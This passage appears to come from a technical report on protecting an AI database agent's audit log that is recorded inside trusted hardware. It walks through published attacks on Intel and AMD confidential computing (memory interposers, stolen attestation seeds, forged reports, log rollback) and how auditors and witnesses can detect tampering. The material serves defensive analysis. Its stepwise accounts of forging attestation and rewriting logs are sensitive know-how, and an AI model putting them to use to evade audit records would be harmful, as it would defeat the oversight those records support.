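A server's processor keeps most of its working data in separate memory modules. Trusted hardware encrypts that data, but anyone who can open the server can insert a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a module and its slot. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built a working version from second-hand parts for under $1,000 and used it on DDR5, the type of memory in current servers. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, writes that the attacker also has to compromise the operating system's kernel, and puts the time needed at three minutes.

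TEE.fail exploits deterministic encryption, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. An attacker can work out a key by recognising repeated values while a program is signing with it. Chuang and colleagues obtained the key that certifies attestation on an Intel machine with the fully trusted status "UpToDate". They could then sign SGX and TDX reports for software that had no hardware protection. They also passed Nvidia's attestation check by presenting a report from a GPU in another computer.

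On AMD servers, the same equipment exposed signing keys used by a popular cryptographic library inside a confidential virtual machine. A recorder's log-signing key could leak in the same way. AMD's newest chips have an option called ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory but doesn't stop a device on the memory bus from reading it.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an interposer, built from $159 of parts, that makes a memory module discard new data. The processor later reads the old data and can't detect that it is out of date, because it still decrypts correctly. The attacker needs one brief visit to install the device, plus control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, the software that starts the server. After the visit, the attack runs entirely in software. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*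 (The Hacker News, 2026) describes it as the first active interposer attack on DDR5.

DDRop does the most damage on Intel's TDX. De Meulemeester and colleagues read a victim's protected memory and then restored the original data, leaving the victim's attestation status unchanged. They also replaced the launch measurement of their own virtual machine with that of a trusted one, and the hardware signed a valid report containing the false measurement. TDX's optional, stronger integrity mode would protect other customers' virtual machines from tampering, but it doesn't prevent the forged measurement.

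### Attacks that need only software

AMD designed its attestation keys so that a firmware update would make a stolen key useless. Each chip has a secret root seed, which the secure processor hashes repeatedly to get a seed for the current firmware version. In simplified form, the seed for version v is

seed_v = H^(255 − v)(root seed),

where H^n means applying the hash function n times. Version 20 gets the result of 235 hashes and version 21 the result of 234. A thief who breaks into version 20 can't calculate the seed for version 21, because that would require reversing the hash.

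In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the root seed from an EPYC 7413, one of the "Milan" chips that introduced SEV-SNP. Anyone with that seed can calculate the keys for every firmware version and sign reports that list the chip as fully up to date. Their attack, BadFuse, requires control of the host and the ability to load older firmware, but not physical access.

*Mior* (2026) describes another software-only attack on SEV-SNP. The attack interferes with the secure processor as the server starts, which leaves part of the table controlling access to protected memory uninitialised. The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, as well as a device such as a graphics card. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the ETH Zurich team could read and change a confidential virtual machine's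 memory in all 1,000 attempts. They also copied a harmless machine's measurement into a malicious one, so the malicious machine's reports described the harmless machine. Both tests succeeded with ciphertext hiding turned on.

Skyfall, published in the same week, reads data but doesn't change it. According to *SKYFALL*, privileged software can sample protected data left in the processor's cache. In tests, the researchers recovered a disk-encryption key from a virtual machine they had altered to pause at the right moment. They say a real attacker could instead step through the machine's instructions until the key appeared.

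Mior resembles an earlier attack called Fabricked. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*, Fabricked gives a malicious host full access to protected memory and lets it forge reports. AMD has patched the flaw behind Fabricked, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists the minimum firmware versions that a verifier should require. Mior uses a separate flaw that this patch doesn't fix.

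| Attack | What the attacker needs | Affected hardware | Fixes as of early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Physical access and control of the operating system | Intel Xeon, 4th and 5th generation and Xeon 6; AMD Zen 5 | None planned |
| DDRop | One brief visit, then control of the hypervisor and BIOS | Intel TDX and server SGX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Intel and AMD had already declared interposer attacks out of scope |
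| BadFuse | Control of the host and its firmware | AMD EPYC Milan | AMD bulletin on the flaw that gives entry; updates don't invalidate a stolen seed |
| Fabricked | Control of the host's software | AMD EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 | Firmware from November and December 2025 |
| Mior | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS, and a suitable device | AMD Zen 5; Zen 3 and Zen 4 possibly, but untested | Security firmware dated 12 August; platform firmware due to reach server makers in December |
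| Skyfall | Control of the hypervisor | AMD EPYC | Microcode dated 12 August; platform firmware due to reach server makers in November |

A fix on AMD's list doesn't protect the recorder until the server maker turns it into a BIOS update and the cloud provider installs it. Most of the software attacks in the table affect AMD, but Intel's processors have flaws too. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* that the two companies disclosed more than 200 vulnerabilities in November, including critical ones in Intel's TDX software, and that some had no fix yet.

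### Attested connections that end elsewhere

An attacker may be able to obtain data meant for trusted hardware without breaking the processor. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden into attested TLS, which combines attestation with the usual encryption for internet connections. A client can verify a genuine server and still encrypt its data for a malicious one. The researchers tested seven ways of binding the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affects systems in use, including the one Meta built to process WhatsApp messages privately.

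For the database agent, the main danger is to secrets that other systems send to the recorder. A key server might check the genuine recorder's report and then send the database password to an attacker's machine, which could use the database without leaving a log entry. The recorder's signed log heads are safer, because the auditor can check their signatures no matter which machine delivers them.

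### What a break does to the log

An attacker who reads the recorder's memory can copy payloads, the keys that encrypt them and the random values that protect the payloads' hashes. The damage depends on which keys the recorder holds. Chuang and colleagues attacked Secret Network, a blockchain whose validating computers all keep the same master key in their enclaves, so a leak from one machine exposed the whole network's confidential data. A recorder that holds only the current epoch key limits the loss to that epoch. Reading the memory leaves every hash and signature valid, so no check of the log will reveal the attack.

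With Mior, or with DDRop on an Intel server, the attacker can also change memory. They could add a manager's approval to entry 4,217 before the recorder hashes it, and the commitment would then cover the false version. They could also rewrite up to 99 earlier entries in the unfinished epoch and recompute the links between them. Forward-secure tags would reveal changes only in entries recorded before the attacker arrived.

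Discarded writes could roll the log back without any change to the recorder's program. Suppose the recorder logs the deletion as entry 4,217 and updates the log head in memory, but DDRop discards the update. The recorder then reads the head for entry 4,216 and links its next entry to that one, which leaves the deletion out of the chain. De Meulemeester and colleagues didn't try this on a log, and the attacker would have to discard the right write. But SEV-SNP's check against replayed memory pages wouldn't prevent it, because the check restrains the hypervisor, not a device on the memory bus.

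Software can have a similar effect. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* describes a setting that a malicious hypervisor can change to make the secure processor copy out-of-date memory, so the guest's latest updates are lost.

An attacker who rolls back the log could also roll back a counter in the recorder's own memory. A counter on a separate chip, as in TrInc, would keep its value and expose the mismatch. The research system ROTE offers intermediate protection, because a technician who can open every server in its group could compromise more machines than it tolerates. Witnesses provide the most dependable check once they have signed the log's newer head.

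### One stolen attestation key

Stealing an attestation key is the most serious break for an audit record, because the thief can then work without the server. Suppose the recorder in the example runs on a Milan chip, and an employee of the cloud provider uses BadFuse to extract the root seed just after entry 5,250 and copies it to a laptop. Seven outside witnesses have already signed log heads covering entries 1 to 5,200.

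On the laptop, the thief runs a modified recorder that accepts any entry. When the auditor sends a nonce, the thief writes a report containing that nonce, the genuine recorder's measurement and the hash of a new log-signing key, then signs the report with a key calculated from the seed. The report passes every check because the nonce is correct, the certificates lead to AMD's root key, the measurement is the expected one and the log-signing key matches the hash.

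Better verification software wouldn't expose a thief who has the chip's private key. A signature check uses only the report, the signature and the public key, and the thief can fill in every field of the report and sign it validly. To tell the thief's reports from the chip's, the auditor needs information from outside the report, such as proof that the real server was switched off when the report arrived.

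The thief can now forge log entries from 5,201 onward, since nobody outside holds a commitment to the last 50 entries. A recorder normally creates a new signing key after a restart, so the thief can explain a new key by claiming that the machine restarted. Even honest witnesses will sign the false entries, because the entries correctly extend the head that the witnesses already have. The thief must first stop the genuine recorder, because its next head would conflict with the forged one. An employee of the cloud provider can do that by shutting down the virtual machine.

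The thief can also invent whole logs. For example, a forged log might show a second agent deleting the customer table, although no such agent ever ran. The witnesses have no earlier head for a new log, so they have no reason to reject it. But their signatures would date from after the theft, so an auditor can guard against invented logs by accepting only those whose first head the witnesses signed before the agent started work.

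Old attestation reports need the same protection. Someone who has stolen the hardware's attestation key and learns the nonce from last year's report can forge another report with the same nonce but a different log-signing key. The auditor should therefore anchor each report, or its hash, with an outside party on the day it arrives.

Rewriting entry 4,217 is much harder, because the witnesses already hold a head that covers it. Even if two of them are dishonest, the rewritten log would have only two of the five signatures it needs. The thief also lacks the old keys for the forward-secure tags.

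A forged report can also cause the key server to release the database password to the laptop. The thief can then delete tables without going through the gateway, and the genuine log will have no entries for those commands.

An attacker who steals the log-signing key can sign log heads immediately, without a new report or a restart that might attract attention, but can't make another program pass attestation. An attacker using Mior or DDRop can make real hardware sign a false measurement, but only while they control an affected machine. A stolen root seed remains useful even after the provider has repaired or scrapped the server.

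### When the theft happened

An auditor can't assume that entries from before an attack's publication date are trustworthy, because the researchers who publish an attack have usually known about it for months. Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) told AMD about another SEV-SNP flaw, described in *BreakFAST*, on 26 September 2025 and published it 228 days later, on 12 May 2026. In that time, the database agent would have written 19.7 million entries.

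AMD listed the flaw that Shen and Qin used to break into the Milan chip in a 2021 security bulletin, without technical details. They reported a working exploit to AMD in January 2026, more than four years later. Anyone else who studied the bulletin could have found the exploit earlier and kept quiet. The absence of known victims is weak evidence that nobody did, because a forged report looks genuine to the people who receive it.

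The date of a fix isn't a reliable starting point for doubt either. AMD's August firmware may stop someone from using Mior on a server where it's installed, but it can't rule out that someone used Mior there in July. The safest starting point is the day a suspect first had the necessary access. If the suspect is the company that owns the server, that may be the day the server arrived.

Outside witnesses limit the consequences of this uncertainty. If they signed a log head in March, someone who steals a key in June can't change the entries that head covers, though an attacker who already controlled the recorder in March could have falsified those entries before the witnesses signed.

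### Whether physical attacks are out of scope

Intel and AMD both exclude attacks like TEE.fail from the protections they promise. Intel (2025) states that its memory encryption provides no integrity or anti-replay protection against attackers with physical access, a limit it says it published in 2021. It did not plan to issue a CVE, the standard identifier for a security flaw, for earlier interposer attacks, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains that position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) likewise announces no fixes.

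AMD hasn't applied the exclusion uniformly. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, it declined to fix an earlier physical attack, but in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, it offers updates for a different one as an extra precaution. The difference may be partly practical. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors through an update.

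The vendors' position is reasonable for a company that rents a server from a large cloud provider. The company may want to falsify its agent's log after an accident, but it can't enter the data centre and open the server. The provider's staff could, but the provider usually has little to gain from tampering and would risk its reputation.

The makers of trusted hardware assume that somebody trustworthy is guarding the machine. That assumption is a poor fit for a company that runs the agent on its own servers, because the operator is then the main suspect and has unlimited physical access. The equipment for a physical attack costs between $159 and $1,000, far less than a lawsuit over a deleted customer database would probably cost. An auditor should therefore treat a valid attestation report as evidence against tampering by outside intruders, but not against tampering by the operator. Chuang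 and colleagues criticise the same mismatch in blockchain systems, where operators anywhere in the world can join by presenting a valid report.

Renting from a provider doesn't remove the danger entirely. De Meulemeester and colleagues point to rogue technicians, tampering during delivery, and governments that compel access. Software attacks such as Mior don't need physical access, and AMD's threat model includes a malicious BIOS. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI notes in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications, but still considers it a significant additional layer of defence. This also holds for audit records, provided they don't depend on trusted hardware alone.

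### Knowing which machine signed the report

An ordinary report shows that a certified chip signed it, but not where the chip is or who controls it. Several remedies add this information.

| Remedy | What it can stop | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| List of approved processors | A report signed with a key from an unlisted machine | Attacks on a listed machine, including BadFuse, Mior and Skyfall |
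| Proof of Cloud | An operator secretly using a server on its own premises | Physical attacks by the provider's own staff; tampering before delivery |
| Ownership endorsement | A machine that the named owner never approved | A dishonest owner, or an intruder on the owner's machines |
| Minimum firmware version | Attacks that an update has fixed, such as Fabricked | BadFuse, TEE.fail and DDRop |
| Revocation | Later use of a key known to be stolen | Everything the thief did before anyone noticed |
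| Recorders on chips from two vendors | A flaw in one vendor's hardware | An insider with access to both servers; false information that reaches both recorders |

The simplest remedy is for the auditor to keep a list of approved processors. Each chip has a unique identifier, and the vendor's certificate ties the attestation key to that identifier. If someone steals a key from an old server bought at auction, the auditor will reject reports forged with it because the chip isn't on the list. The list doesn't help when the thief steals from an approved chip, which is how the thief in the example got the seed.

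Someone also has to confirm that each listed chip is in a guarded building. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) bases this check on a TPM that the cloud provider certifies. The verifier checks that the TPM's measurements match those in the TDX report, which ties the virtual machine to one of the provider's servers. An operator running its recorder on a TDX server in its own office can then no longer claim that the recorder runs at Google.

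Rezabek and colleagues explicitly trust the data centre, arguing that a provider would lose more from physically attacking its own customers than it could gain. That argument is less convincing for a bribed technician than for the provider itself. When the provider manages the virtual machines, the TPM is often software that depends on the hypervisor, so a compromised host can undermine it. Rezabek and colleagues built their prototype on Intel TDX at Google Cloud. The company in the example couldn't use it on its AMD server because SEV-SNP currently lacks the measurements the prototype needs.

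### Endorsements by the owner

Ownership endorsements do not need a TPM. In *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026), an organisation signs a certificate for the identifier of every chip it manages. The auditor checks the attestation report as usual, then checks that the chip identifier in the report also appears in the organisation's certificate. The extra step took about 5 milliseconds on Intel servers, compared with the 550 milliseconds Sakurai cites for a signed statement from a physical TPM and 300 for one from a virtual TPM.

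Processor makers offer similar schemes. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements cover only its own SGX and TDX. AMD can give a cloud provider its own attestation key, called a VLEK, but apparently doesn't offer this to other organisations. Shen and Qin add that the chip's own key protects the delivery of the VLEK, so a thief with the root seed might obtain the VLEK too. TEE Anchor covers Intel, AMD and Arm designs, although Sakurai could test the Arm version only in emulation.

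Sakurai also argues that TEE Anchor can mitigate the diversion of attested connections, because the verifier learns which organisation manages the machine. But the threat model excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own servers. If the company that runs the agent signs the endorsements, it can endorse a server on its own premises and then physically attack it. For an audit record, the endorsement therefore has to come from an organisation with no stake in the dispute, such as an independent cloud provider. Even that endorsement would not stop a rogue administrator at the provider from using BadFuse, since the stolen key belongs to a chip that the provider has endorsed.

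### Revoking keys and requiring updates

A verifier can refuse reports from outdated firmware, and should do so as soon as the fixed version is available. This works against Fabricked because an unpatched chip can only report its real version. If AMD's fix for Mior also raises the reported version, the same rule will work against Mior. But someone who has stolen the root seed can sign a report with any version in it, so the only safe response to BadFuse is to stop accepting that chip.

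The vendor can revoke a stolen key's certificate so that verifiers reject it, but someone first has to discover the theft and report it, and the vendor may take time to act. Sakurai points out that an organisation with its own certificates can revoke them faster. But a verifier that works offline or doesn't check for revoked certificates will keep accepting the forged reports.

Revoking the stolen key doesn't distinguish the thief's reports from the genuine ones the same chip signed earlier, so reporting a suspected theft would also cast doubt on the company's honest entries. This gives the company an incentive not to report it. Log heads that witnesses signed before the theft reduce that doubt, because the witnesses' signatures give the auditor evidence of the heads' dates that doesn't depend on the revoked key.

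### Recorders from two vendors

The company could also send every call through two gateways, one on an AMD server and one on an Intel server. Each gateway would have its own recorder and log, and the auditor would require both logs. BadFuse, Mior and Skyfall would affect only the AMD side, so a false entry there would conflict with the Intel log.

The physical attacks TEE.fail and DDRop both affect Intel and AMD servers, and the parts for two DDRop devices cost about $318. If an Intel server and an AMD server are in the same room, a single technician could attack both. Placing them in separate data centres with different staff would protect better against physical attacks than choosing different chips.

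Two recorders don't automatically give two layers of protection against missing entries. Suppose calls pass through an AMD gateway and then an Intel gateway before reaching the database. An attacker who controls the Intel gateway can send the database a command that never passed through the AMD gateway and leave it out of the Intel log, so neither log will contain it. To prevent this, the database would have to accept only commands that both gateways had signed.

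## Checking the record and finding out which layer failed

Recorders, witnesses and copies protect a log only if somebody checks what they hold. Suppose the company's largest customer finds its records missing and blames the agent. The company replies that the agent did nothing unusual, and it gives the log to an auditor. The recorder ran in a confidential virtual machine, five of seven witnesses must sign each log head, and two outside organisations hold encrypted copies of the payloads.

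### The order of the checks

Each check relies on values that earlier checks established. For example, a proof that entry 4,217 belongs to the log is worthless if the operator supplied the log head, because the operator could have built a new log shortly before the check.

The auditor therefore starts with the log's public key, the witnesses' keys and the attestation values that the parties agreed on before the dispute. Keys supplied with the log are much weaker evidence. For example, NovaFabric, an open-source recorder for agents, exports signed bundles that include the signing key. As Seyedkazemi Ardebili explains in *NovaFabric* (2026), a bundle that passes verification with its own key is internally consistent, but anyone could have signed it. Unless the auditor supplies the expected key separately, the software reports that it hasn't tied the signer to a known key.

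The auditor then asks all seven witnesses for their heads, even though five would satisfy the rule, because the other two may have signed something different. Next, the auditor checks the log's signature on each head, finds the attestation report for that signing key, and looks up the chip and firmware in the current revocation lists. Revoking a stolen key doesn't invalidate heads that witnesses signed before the theft, so the auditor notes when each witness signed.

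Once the heads are settled, the company has to prove that each one extends the one before it, up to the newest. It then supplies inclusion proofs for the disputed entries and a few on either side. The auditor decrypts the payloads and checks that they match the hashes in those entries.

The last two checks are for missing items. An agent that makes one call a second should produce 864 heads a day, and every intent record should have a result. Finally, the auditor compares the log with the database's own log, the firewall's records, any signed receipts, and what the managers named in approvals remember.

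| Check | What a failure shows | Possible innocent causes | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads from witnesses | Outsiders signed a different log, or none | Network outage; a test recorder using the real key | Ask every witness and keep all conflicting heads |
| Signature on the head | The expected key didn't sign this head | New key after a restart; outdated key list | Find the attestation report for the key that did |
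| Attestation and revocations | The program, chip or firmware isn't an agreed one, or its key is no longer trusted | Software update missing from the list; expired certificate | Rebuild the program from source; rely on heads witnessed earlier |
| Each head extends the last | Someone changed the history | Flipped bit; badly restored database | Find the last two heads that agree and search the next epoch |
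| Inclusion of an entry | The entry differs from the committed one, or was never committed | Unfinished epoch; changed format | Use the verifier from that date; test neighbouring entries |
| Payload matches its hash | This isn't the payload that the recorder committed to | Re-encoded text; missing random value; disk damage | Try the outside copies and keep the one that matches |
| Gaps and late heads | Entries are missing, or were open to change for longer | Crash; overload; witness outage | Get outage records from the witnesses and the cloud provider |
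| Outside observations | The log lacks an action or misdescribes one, or the other source is wrong | Clock differences; retries; expired records | Match by call number, then look for a third source |

Because every failure has innocent explanations, a verifier needs more than two possible results. *waxseal*, a Python library that keeps hash chains for agents, returns different codes for an intact log, a broken one, and one with entries that it can't check. It separately reports how many writes never reached storage, and distinguishes zero from unknown. The auditor's findings should keep these distinctions, because counting an uncheckable entry as valid could hide a gap, and counting it as forged could accuse someone without evidence.

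The verifier may also be wrong. According to Seyedkazemi Ardebili, one of NovaFabric's web interfaces used to report tampered bundles as valid. An auditor could probably catch such a bug by using a second verifier from a different developer, or by running the first one on a log they had deliberately damaged.

### A stolen key and dishonest witnesses

Suppose a thief copies only the log-signing key, just after the witnesses have signed a head covering entry 5,200. The thief writes 100 false entries, signs a head for them and sends it to the witnesses before the recorder finishes its own epoch. Honest witnesses sign the false head, as they would if an attestation key had been stolen, and then refuse the recorder's genuine head.

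The company will therefore learn of the theft within about 100 seconds if somebody is watching for refusals. Everything up to entry 5,200 remains protected. For the next 100 entries, the auditor has two signed histories, and the witnesses have endorsed the false one. The auditor can use the forward-secure tags to identify the real one, because the thief didn't have the recorder's current tag key. But if the thief avoids the witnesses and shows a forged head to someone who checks only the log's signature, the forgery may go unnoticed.

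After a signing key is stolen, the parties need a cut-off time after which they no longer trust its signatures. In May 2020, DigiCert, a company that issues website certificates, found that attackers might have obtained the signing key of its CT2 certificate log through flaws in server-management software. DigiCert's *Moving forward* (2020) asked other certificate authorities to replace any promise the log had signed after 5 p.m. on 2 May, the day before the announcement. Earlier certificates kept working because browsers required promises from several logs. An agent's log usually has no second log as a backup, so the cut-off should depend on when the witnesses signed rather than on the date in the head.

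Dishonest witnesses are harder to notice. With seven witnesses and a threshold of five, three dishonest ones are enough to support two histories, each signed by all three and a different two of the honest witnesses. The parties then can't be sure that everyone sees the same log. The dishonest witnesses can't create the second history alone, because it also needs the log's signature. Any head that a customer or auditor kept from before the split still protects the entries it covers.

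An auditor who contacts only the five witnesses that the operator recommends won't detect the split. If the auditor asks all seven, two of the four honest witnesses will report one head and the other two will report a conflicting one. The auditor can also identify the three witnesses who signed both heads, unless somebody stole their keys.

### Missing payloads, late heads and unrecorded actions

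If the company loses its payload store and no copy survives, the auditor can still prove that entry 4,217 exists, that it was a database call, and where it comes in the log, but its contents are lost. The database host might supply the text of the command, but the auditor would need the exact, complete payload and the random value that the recorder added to check it against the hash.

The loss may go unnoticed until somebody tries to open an entry, because the recorder can keep producing valid heads. *Yeti CT log database issue* (2022) discusses a reported database failure at DigiCert in September 2022. In that discussion, Joe DeBlasio pointed out that the logs were still issuing new heads, which Kurt Roeckx thought came from a 12-hour delay between generating a head and publishing it. A recent head is therefore poor evidence that the data it covers is safe. An operator with something to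 hide might also claim an accidental loss, so the contract should specify who bears the consequences of a missing payload.

An operator who delays anchoring can't change anything covered by the last witnessed head, but later entries stay exposed for longer. If the recorder is an ordinary program, the operator could rewrite those entries. With an attested recorder, the operator is mainly limited to destroying the log or restoring an earlier state.

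Someone with the schedule can notice a late head but may not find it suspicious. If ordinary faults delay 1% of heads, the database agent will have eight or nine late ones every day. A patient operator could also make every head ten minutes late, so that a ten-minute delay after the customer table disappears looks normal. The parties should therefore set a maximum delay in advance. The auditor can also compare the delays around a disputed action with those on ordinary days.

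An action that bypasses the recorder leaves the log incomplete but doesn't make any cryptographic check fail. Outside records may reveal the action, and so may its consequences. If entry 4,218 shows that the customer table doesn't exist, but the log has no earlier deletion, something outside the log must have removed the table. This clue appears only if a later recorded action touches the missing data. The auditor then looks for the route the action took, because the agent may have used it before.

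### The flipped bit in Yeti 2022

On 30 June 2021, Cert Spotter, a program that monitors certificate logs, raised an alert about DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log. The root it had calculated from the first 65,569,149 entries differed from the root DigiCert had signed. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021), written by Cert Spotter's developer, traces the problem to entry 65,562,066, whose hash wasn't in the tree.

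DigiCert reported that the entry had "shifted one bit" before it signed the head. Ayer tested this explanation by flipping each bit of the correct hash. One of the altered hashes was in the tree and led to the signed root. The two hashes in Ayer's message to the mailing list show that the first byte had changed from 183 to 182.

DigiCert couldn't repair the log. It would have needed data that produced exactly the damaged hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find any. It also couldn't issue a corrected head, because it had already published one for that number of entries. O'Brien (2021), in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, announced that Chrome would retire the log on 21 July. He wrote that there was no evidence DigiCert was at fault, and that failing hardware or even cosmic rays can cause such errors. Websites whose certificates already included the log's promises generally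 didn't need to do anything.

A one-bit difference between two hashes is strong evidence against a forged entry, because changing an entry normally alters about half of the 256 bits in its hash. The chance that an edited entry's hash would differ from the original by exactly one bit is 256 in 2^256, or 1 in 2^248. But someone could flip a bit deliberately to make a log unusable, and an operator who expected a damaging audit might want to.

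In *Handing random bitflips*, a discussion of software-signing logs, haydentherapper explains that if a bit flips in a stored entry after the program has hashed it, the operator can correct the entry without changing the tree. If the bit flips before hashing, the tree will contain the hash of the damaged entry.

An agent's recorder can guard against damaged hashes with little extra work by reading back the stored entries and recalculating the root before it sends each head. If a damaged hash still gets through, the company may lose the proof for only one entry, because proofs for the others can use the damaged hash as it is and still lead to the signed root.

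### Changed formats and moved databases

A format change can make thousands of unaltered entries fail verification at once. *waxseal* describes an unnamed production system whose developers added fields to the data covered by the hash without marking which entries used the old rule. The verifier applied the new rule to the whole log, and every old entry failed. In August 2026, a release of beads, a memory tool for agents, accidentally included a change to its database format. When its developers returned to the earlier version, a safety check prevented it from opening the newer database, and the only workaround disabled that check entirely.

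The pattern of failures helps distinguish a format change from tampering. If the format changed, every entry from before a software update will fail, while the entries after it pass. The auditor should then check the older entries with the verifier that was in use when the recorder wrote them. waxseal avoids the problem by including a hash of the format's description in every entry, so the verifier checks each one under its own rule.

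If waxseal doesn't know an entry's format, it reports that it can't check the entry and doesn't call it tampered. That is a sensible default, but an attacker might edit an entry and label it with an invented format to avoid a report of tampering. The company can prevent this by anchoring a description of each new format before using it.

Moving a database can produce equally suspicious results. In December 2021, the certificate authority Let's Encrypt moved its Oak logs to separate databases, and the copying tool failed to copy some records. *Oak 2022* (Gable, 2022) explains that when somebody resubmitted one of the affected certificates, the log didn't recognise it and stored it again with a new timestamp. The original entry then pointed to the new data. For more than three months, the log supplied 370 old entries with the wrong timestamps, although the tree still held the correct hashes.

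Those entries would have looked to an auditor like payloads that somebody had altered. Let's Encrypt restored the log from copies of the originals that Google had made before the move.

### How false alarms weaken true ones

Gable's team first looked for damaged entries by searching for timestamps that were out of order, and found 3,483 candidates. The team then compared these with Google's copy and found that only 370 were wrong, so about nine in ten were false alarms.

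Attacks are also a rare cause of failure in certificate logs. Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* lists 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, and the root cause of only one was a security compromise. Four have unknown causes, though Ayer suspects ordinary trouble with adding certificates to the tree. Logs published inconsistent heads, the usual sign of equivocation, after one operator reused a key for a test log and another connected a test log to production data. In six cases, operators never added certificates they had promised to add. A signed promise for entry 4,217 with no matching entry would therefore prove that the log keeper broke its promise, but not that it did so deliberately.

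These proportions may not apply to an agent's log, whose operator can have a much stronger motive to cheat, but they show why the number of false alarms matters. The database agent fills 315,360 epochs a year, so if ordinary faults cause one epoch in 1,000 to fail a check, there would be about 315 false alarms a year. If somebody also tampers with the log once a year, only 1 alarm in 316 would be true. Reducing the fault rate to 1 in 100,000 would leave about three false alarms a year, and roughly one alarm in four would be true.

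In the first case, the staff would reasonably expect the next alarm to be another fault. An intruder could exploit that by tampering during a software update, when everyone expects mismatches. In a later dispute, the operator could point to hundreds of harmless alarms and argue that the disputed one was no different.

Hicks notes that a system's overall error rate can help people judge a single disputed event, but that operators often control the records of known errors. One example in the survey is Horizon, the accounting software behind one of Britain's biggest miscarriages of justice. The company should log every alarm, with its explanation and evidence, and have witnesses sign those records too, so that it can't choose which errors to disclose. Brömme similarly proposes anchoring verification reports as a separate stream.

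### Three accounts of one deletion

Suppose a separate hosting company runs the database in the customer's dispute and keeps its own log. The agent started at 13:00. The recorder has no hardware counter, and the company never set it to seal an epoch early for high-risk calls. The auditor collects three accounts.

| Source | What it shows |
|---|---|
| The company's log | Entry 4,217 is a backup check at 14:24:17. There is no deletion |
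| The database host's log | Call 4,217 deleted the customer table at 14:10:17. Another call 4,217 checked a backup at 14:24:17 |
| The witnesses | Two signed a head for 4,300 entries at 14:11:41. The other five signed a different head for 4,300 entries at 14:25:41 |

The company's log passes most of the checks. Five witnesses have signed its head, which is enough, and its signatures, attestation report, inclusion proofs and forward-secure tags are all valid. But the log has a 14-minute gap before entry 4,217, which the company attributes to a crash.

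A copy held by one of the outside organisations is evidence that the database host did not invent the deletion. That organisation had received the first version of the epoch before the gap. In its copy, entry 4,217 is the deletion, and the hashes lead to the head that the first two witnesses signed. The database host had no part in creating that head.

The evidence doesn't point to dishonest witnesses either, since none of them signed both heads. The five had last signed a head for 4,200 entries, and the later head correctly extended it, so they had no reason to refuse. The two who had seen the first version refused to sign the second.

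A thief with the log-signing key could have signed the second head but couldn't have made valid tags for its entries. The outside copy also includes the tag for the deletion, and the auditor finds that it was made with the same single-use key, K_4217, as the tag for the backup check. A working recorder overwrites each key after one entry, so either the recorder must have gone back to its state just after entry 4,216 or somebody must have run a copy of that state. The layer that most likely failed is the recorder's rollback protection.

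This could still have been an accident. The recorder saved its state after every entry, so an ordinary restart should have loaded the state saved after entry 4,300, but a disk fault could have destroyed the most recent states. If an accident were equally likely to restore any of the last 1,000 states, the chance of restoring the one just before the deletion would be 1 in 1,000. Someone who wanted to hide the deletion would choose that state. The auditor should ask the cloud provider who restarted the machine, from which saved state, and whether newer states existed.

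Under Treitz and Künnemann's standard, a protocol should identify everyone whose misconduct caused the problem and nobody who is innocent. The evidence here clears the five witnesses, even though they signed the misleading history. It doesn't yet show whether the culprit was a dishonest cloud provider or a company employee with permission to restore the machine.

An auditor who stopped after finding five valid signatures would have accepted the company's log. Without the outside copy, the auditor would have known that a second history existed but would have had to rely on the database host for its contents. Early sealing would have prevented the problem, because five witnesses would have signed the intent record before the table was deleted.

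### Who checks in practice

Certificate Transparency produces many proofs, but relatively few people check them. Chrome audits only a sample of certificates, and Meiklejohn and colleagues note that outsiders can't tell whether a log's appointed auditors are doing their job.

Monitors can fall behind even when someone is willing to run them. In *Problems monitoring Yeti2025* (2025), Bas Westerbaan reported a backlog of about 100 million entries. His monitor could download about 70 entries a second, while the log was growing by about 120 a second. At those rates, the backlog would grow by more than four million entries a day.

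Monitors that keep up with new entries may still read each one only once. Gable believes that most of them never return to old entries, which is why the wrong timestamps in Oak went unnoticed for so long. A dishonest log operator could wait until the monitors had read the entries and then supply altered ones to everyone else. Treitz and Künnemann also point out that an operator may be able to recognise a monitor by how it requests data and show it a different version. The auditor of an agent's log should therefore reread old entries, and sometimes request them through an ordinary customer's account.

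A random sample is unlikely to include such rare damage. Gable's team searched about 160 million entries, of which 370 were wrong, or roughly 1 in 434,000. An auditor would need a random sample of about 1.3 million entries for a 95% chance of including at least one wrong entry. The auditor could instead check every entry. The team's search for out-of-order timestamps took just under eight hours, and at that speed, a year of the database agent's entries would take about an hour and a half.

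Let's Encrypt was already testing its own log when the fault occurred. Its monitoring program regularly resubmitted old certificates, for which the log should have returned the original promises. When the damaged log returned new promises instead, the program saved them and raised no alarm. The program had also submitted most, and possibly all, of the duplicate certificates that caused the damage.

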